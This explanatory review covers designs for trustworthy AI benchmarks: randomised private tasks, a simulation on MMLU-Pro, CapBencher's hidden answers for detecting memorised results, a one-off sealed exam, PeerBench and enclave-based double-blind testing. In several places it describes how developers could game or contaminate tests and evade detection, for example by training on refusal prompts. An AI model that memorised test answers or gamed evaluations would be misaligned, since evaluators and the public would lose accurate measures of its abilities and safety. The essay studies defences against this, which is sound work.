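Truong and colleagues acknowledge research in which secrecy backfires. In one model, the evaluator's rule becomes less accurate because the evaluator doesn't know what people believe about it. In another, people who pool their results can work out a hidden rule better than people with no one to share with. Large developers that test many models could have the same advantage over small developers.

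### Randomised tests and leaks

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a companion paper, apply this reasoning to AI developers. In their model, a "task" can be anything that produces a score, from one prompt to a whole benchmark. Some tasks matter more to society than others. The evaluator knows about only some of them, and the developer may know about others from its own private testing. The social value of a model θ is its weighted average score:

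u(θ) = Σ μ(f) × f(θ)

where f(θ) is the model's score on task f, and μ(f) is that task's share of the total importance.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. No such list can guarantee the best result for society unless the evaluator knows every task. The proposed alternative is to draw one task at random from the evaluator's private list after the developer has chosen its model. The developer then prepares for each task according to how likely it thinks that task is. If π(f) is the share of probability it gives to task f, then

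loss of social value ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π)

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares.

Suppose resisting attacks, protecting privacy and avoiding emotional harm account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the total importance, but the developer expects to be tested on them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The distance is half of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1, or 0.1. If scores run from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.4. No loss can exceed 1 on this scale, so the guarantee is useless once the distance reaches 0.25.

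A random draw encourages work on tasks that the evaluator has never thought of only if the developer wrongly believes that the evaluator might test them. That mistake is plausible for a developer that knows little about the test, but less so for a company whose employees helped to write it, as some did for AILuminate.

A score based on one random task is too noisy for most readers. Drawing k tasks reduces the variance of the score to roughly σ²/k, where σ² is the variance between tasks, but it also shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests. After t rounds with N tasks in existence,

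loss of social value ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + N)

If 10 of 400 tasks are drawn each round, this guarantee becomes worthless in the 14th round. Drawing 40 tasks would roughly halve the random error in each score, but the guarantee would become worthless in the fourth round. These figures are worst-case bounds, so they don't predict how quickly a real test would fail. The formula also assumes that the developer knows every task and starts with beliefs that match the tasks' importance.

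*Strategic Evaluation* proposes that the evaluator look for neglected tasks through incident reports, user complaints and audits, and shift its test towards them. After ten rounds, about 35% of the original bias remains if each correction replaces 10% of the test, and about 11% remains if each replaces 20%. Some error persists in both cases because the corrections are imperfect. Writing new questions about the same subjects doesn't reduce the bias, because the developer still learns which subjects to prepare for.

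### The experiment on MMLU-Pro

The researchers tested their model on data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They used the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills, then built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew about only 90 tasks, which required four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed amount of ability to divide among all eight.

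When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer concentrated on the skills those tasks required, and publishing more tasks didn't solve the problem. Under a random draw, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result for society. Developers that knew about fewer skills did worse.

The researchers then simulated 200 rounds. Without corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks each round. With corrections of 10% or 20%, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating the test, which the researchers say many benchmarks do by default.

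The experiment used a simulated developer that behaved as the theory assumes, so it couldn't show whether real companies respond to uncertainty in this way. It does show that the theory's main predictions hold for tasks that overlap as real exam questions do. The result also depends on the fixed budget, since a company that can improve privacy without neglecting anything else has less reason to specialise. Better evidence would come from comparing developers' safety work before and after a well-known benchmark hid its tasks.

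Frequent corrections may also be unrealistic. The researchers say that HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while others produced hundreds every year.

### Publishing questions without the full answers

*CapBencher* makes the questions public and partly hides the answers, which is the reverse of the compromise that Truong and colleagues favour. Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane describe an earlier version of the method in *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers*. They change the question "What is 3 times 6?" by telling the model to add or subtract 1 at random. Both 17 and 19 are then correct, but the benchmark's creator records only one of them, also chosen at random. A model that can multiply but hasn't seen the recorded answer will match it half the time. Someone who sees the recorded answer 19 can't tell from it whether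 the original answer was 18 or 20.

If a test has 1,000 such questions, an honest model's expected score can't exceed 50%. The standard error at that cap is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 56% is 3.8 standard errors above the cap. An honest model would score that high by chance less than once in 10,000 tests, so a model that does has almost certainly learned some of the recorded answers, through its training data or repeated attempts at the test.

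The alarm is less reliable for weaker models. If a model has memorised a share m of the recorded answers and can solve a share p of the other questions, its expected score is

m + (1 − m) × p/2

A model that can solve every question reaches 56% by memorising 12% of the answers. A model that can solve 80% of the questions has to memorise about 27% of the answers to reach the same score. If this second model memorises only 10%, it scores 46%, which raises no alarm. But doubling that score, the obvious way to undo the cap, gives an estimate that the model can solve 92% of the questions instead of 80%.

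The cap also makes scores less precise. For an honest model that can solve 80% of 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error grows from about 2.5 points on the ordinary test to 6 points after doubling the capped score. Ishida and colleagues describe the variance of their estimator as only slightly higher, but anyone comparing two strong models would notice this loss of precision.

In their experiments, the capped and ordinary versions of nine benchmarks ranked models almost identically, with a Kendall's τ of 0.96, which means about 98% of pairs of models came out in the same order. The method also detected models trained on translations of the test, though less easily when the language was very different from the original. Giving each question four correct answers lowers the cap to 25%, which exposes memorisation sooner but makes genuine progress harder to measure.

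### Does this work for refusal tests?

All nine benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Some safety tests do too, such as WMDP (multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge) and BBQ (questions about stereotypes). *CapBencher*'s method should suit these safety tests.

This method doesn't suit an ordinary refusal test, where the right response to every harmful request is to refuse and the grader accepts any wording. A perfectly safe model should score 100%, so no score is suspiciously high. The evaluator could accept only half of the valid refusals, but the result would no longer be a useful measure of safety.

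A second version of Ishida and colleagues' method, which leaves the true answer visible and asks the model to add a random word, such as "apple" or "orange", might help. An evaluator could ask for such a word after every refusal and grade it separately. A model that had memorised published refusals would match the recorded words more than half the time. But a developer could avoid detection by training on the same prompts with its own refusals. The strange instruction would also make the test easy for the model to recognise.

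### A sealed exam

Hidden questions lose their value once developers have seen them, so an evaluator can use them once and then publish them. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose such an exam for language models. The organisers would publish the rules in advance, including time limits and answer formats, but keep even the types of task secret. Developers would commit to one version of a model before the exam. The organisers would run every model with the same software, then release the tasks, the code and the results.

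The organisers would publish a hash of the encrypted tasks beforehand to show that they hadn't changed the tasks after seeing who was winning. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Anyone could check the published hash against the files released later. A match would show that the organisers had kept the same tasks, but not that the tasks were good or that nobody had leaked them.

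Cruz and Aji cite evidence that fresh questions matter. When other researchers wrote new school maths problems to match a popular public set, some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems. But Cruz and Aji haven't run an Olympiad, so they can't show that their design works. They also warn that a small set of tasks may favour some models by luck.

Users would have to trust the committee that holds the tasks and the people who run the exam. When a developer offers a model only through its own servers, users would also have to trust the developer not to change the model during the exam. Cruz and Aji would repeat some questions to look for inconsistent answers, and report models tested this way separately from those the organisers run themselves. For safety tests, publishing everything afterwards could spread working attacks. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying or redacting dangerous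 material, but outsiders would then be unable to check some of the most important questions.

### PeerBench

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes running AI tests more like supervised exams. Tests would run on identical sealed computers and use secret questions, which would be replaced regularly and published once retired. The team also built a prototype, PeerBench, in which many contributors, rather than one organisation, write the tests.

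A contributor registers a fingerprint of a test, runs it on the participating models and records their answers. At least three reviewers rate its quality from −1 to 2. PeerBench then gives the test a weight in the models' overall scores:

weight = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation/100))

A test with a quality of 1.5 from a contributor with a reputation of 100 gets a weight of 1.35. A test with a quality of 0 still gets 0.6 if its contributor has a reputation of 200 or more, so a respected contributor's poor test can affect the ranking. Reviewers gain reputation by agreeing with the final consensus and can see one another's ratings, so a reviewer who reports a fault that everyone else missed may lose reputation.

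The prototype lacks some of the protections in the original plan. Contributors send their questions to the developers' own servers, not to a sealed computer. PeerBench also prioritizes scoring new models immediately, on tests that earlier models from the same developer may have already received. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They say the fairest method is to test all models at the same time on unused questions, but this would require a constant supply of good questions and make developers wait.

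PeerBench's users have to trust contributors not to leak or sell their tests. They also depend on the reviewers and on the central server that schedules the reviews and publishes the rankings. PeerBench reveals random parts of live tests to reviewers and publishes the rest when the tests are retired, so others can eventually catch some kinds of cheating. A contributor who secretly shows a test to one developer would be much harder to catch.

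### Double-blind evaluation

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a model without showing the developer the questions or the evaluator the model's weights. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory.

Before sending anything, both sides request from the enclave an attestation, a signed list of fingerprints of the software it is running. They check these against the fingerprints of the software they agreed on. Each side also approves the other's code. A company can hide parts of its code, but those parts may use only approved operations that can't send data out. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

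The researchers tried this with Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using questions from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, handled the questions and judged the answers. In another pilot, Singapore's AI safety institute used private prompts about content that is harmful in that country. Trask and colleagues describe how the tests worked but don't report how safe the model's answers were.

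The pilots were less secure than the full design. Gemini's software included proprietary parts that the team couldn't replace in time, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting or restricting all the code. Outsiders couldn't rebuild every part of the enclave's software to check its fingerprint. Google also supplied the cloud computer and the services that signed and verified the attestation.

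An enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together to break it. In these pilots, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model, so the evaluators had to trust the company they were testing. Half of the paper's 30 authors also work at Google. This doesn't mean Google looked at the questions, but a test on another company's cloud, with an independent attestation service, would be more convincing.

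| Scheme | Built so far | Only proposed | Whom users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Olympiad | Nothing | The whole exam | The organisers, and developers that run their own models |
| PeerBench | A prototype that scores models on request | Sealed computers and regular simultaneous exams | Contributors, reviewers and the central server |
| Double Blind Evals | Pilots with one Google model | Full code checks, and tests of models too large for one machine | The chip makers and, in the pilots, Google |

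Even a perfect enclave would hide the questions from the public as well as the developer. The evaluator could address this by publishing a fingerprint of the questions before the test and the questions themselves after retiring them, as Cruz and Aji suggest for their exam. Customers would also need assurance that the developer had loaded the same model it sells. According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code reviews, rather than the extra computing, which adds less than 5%.
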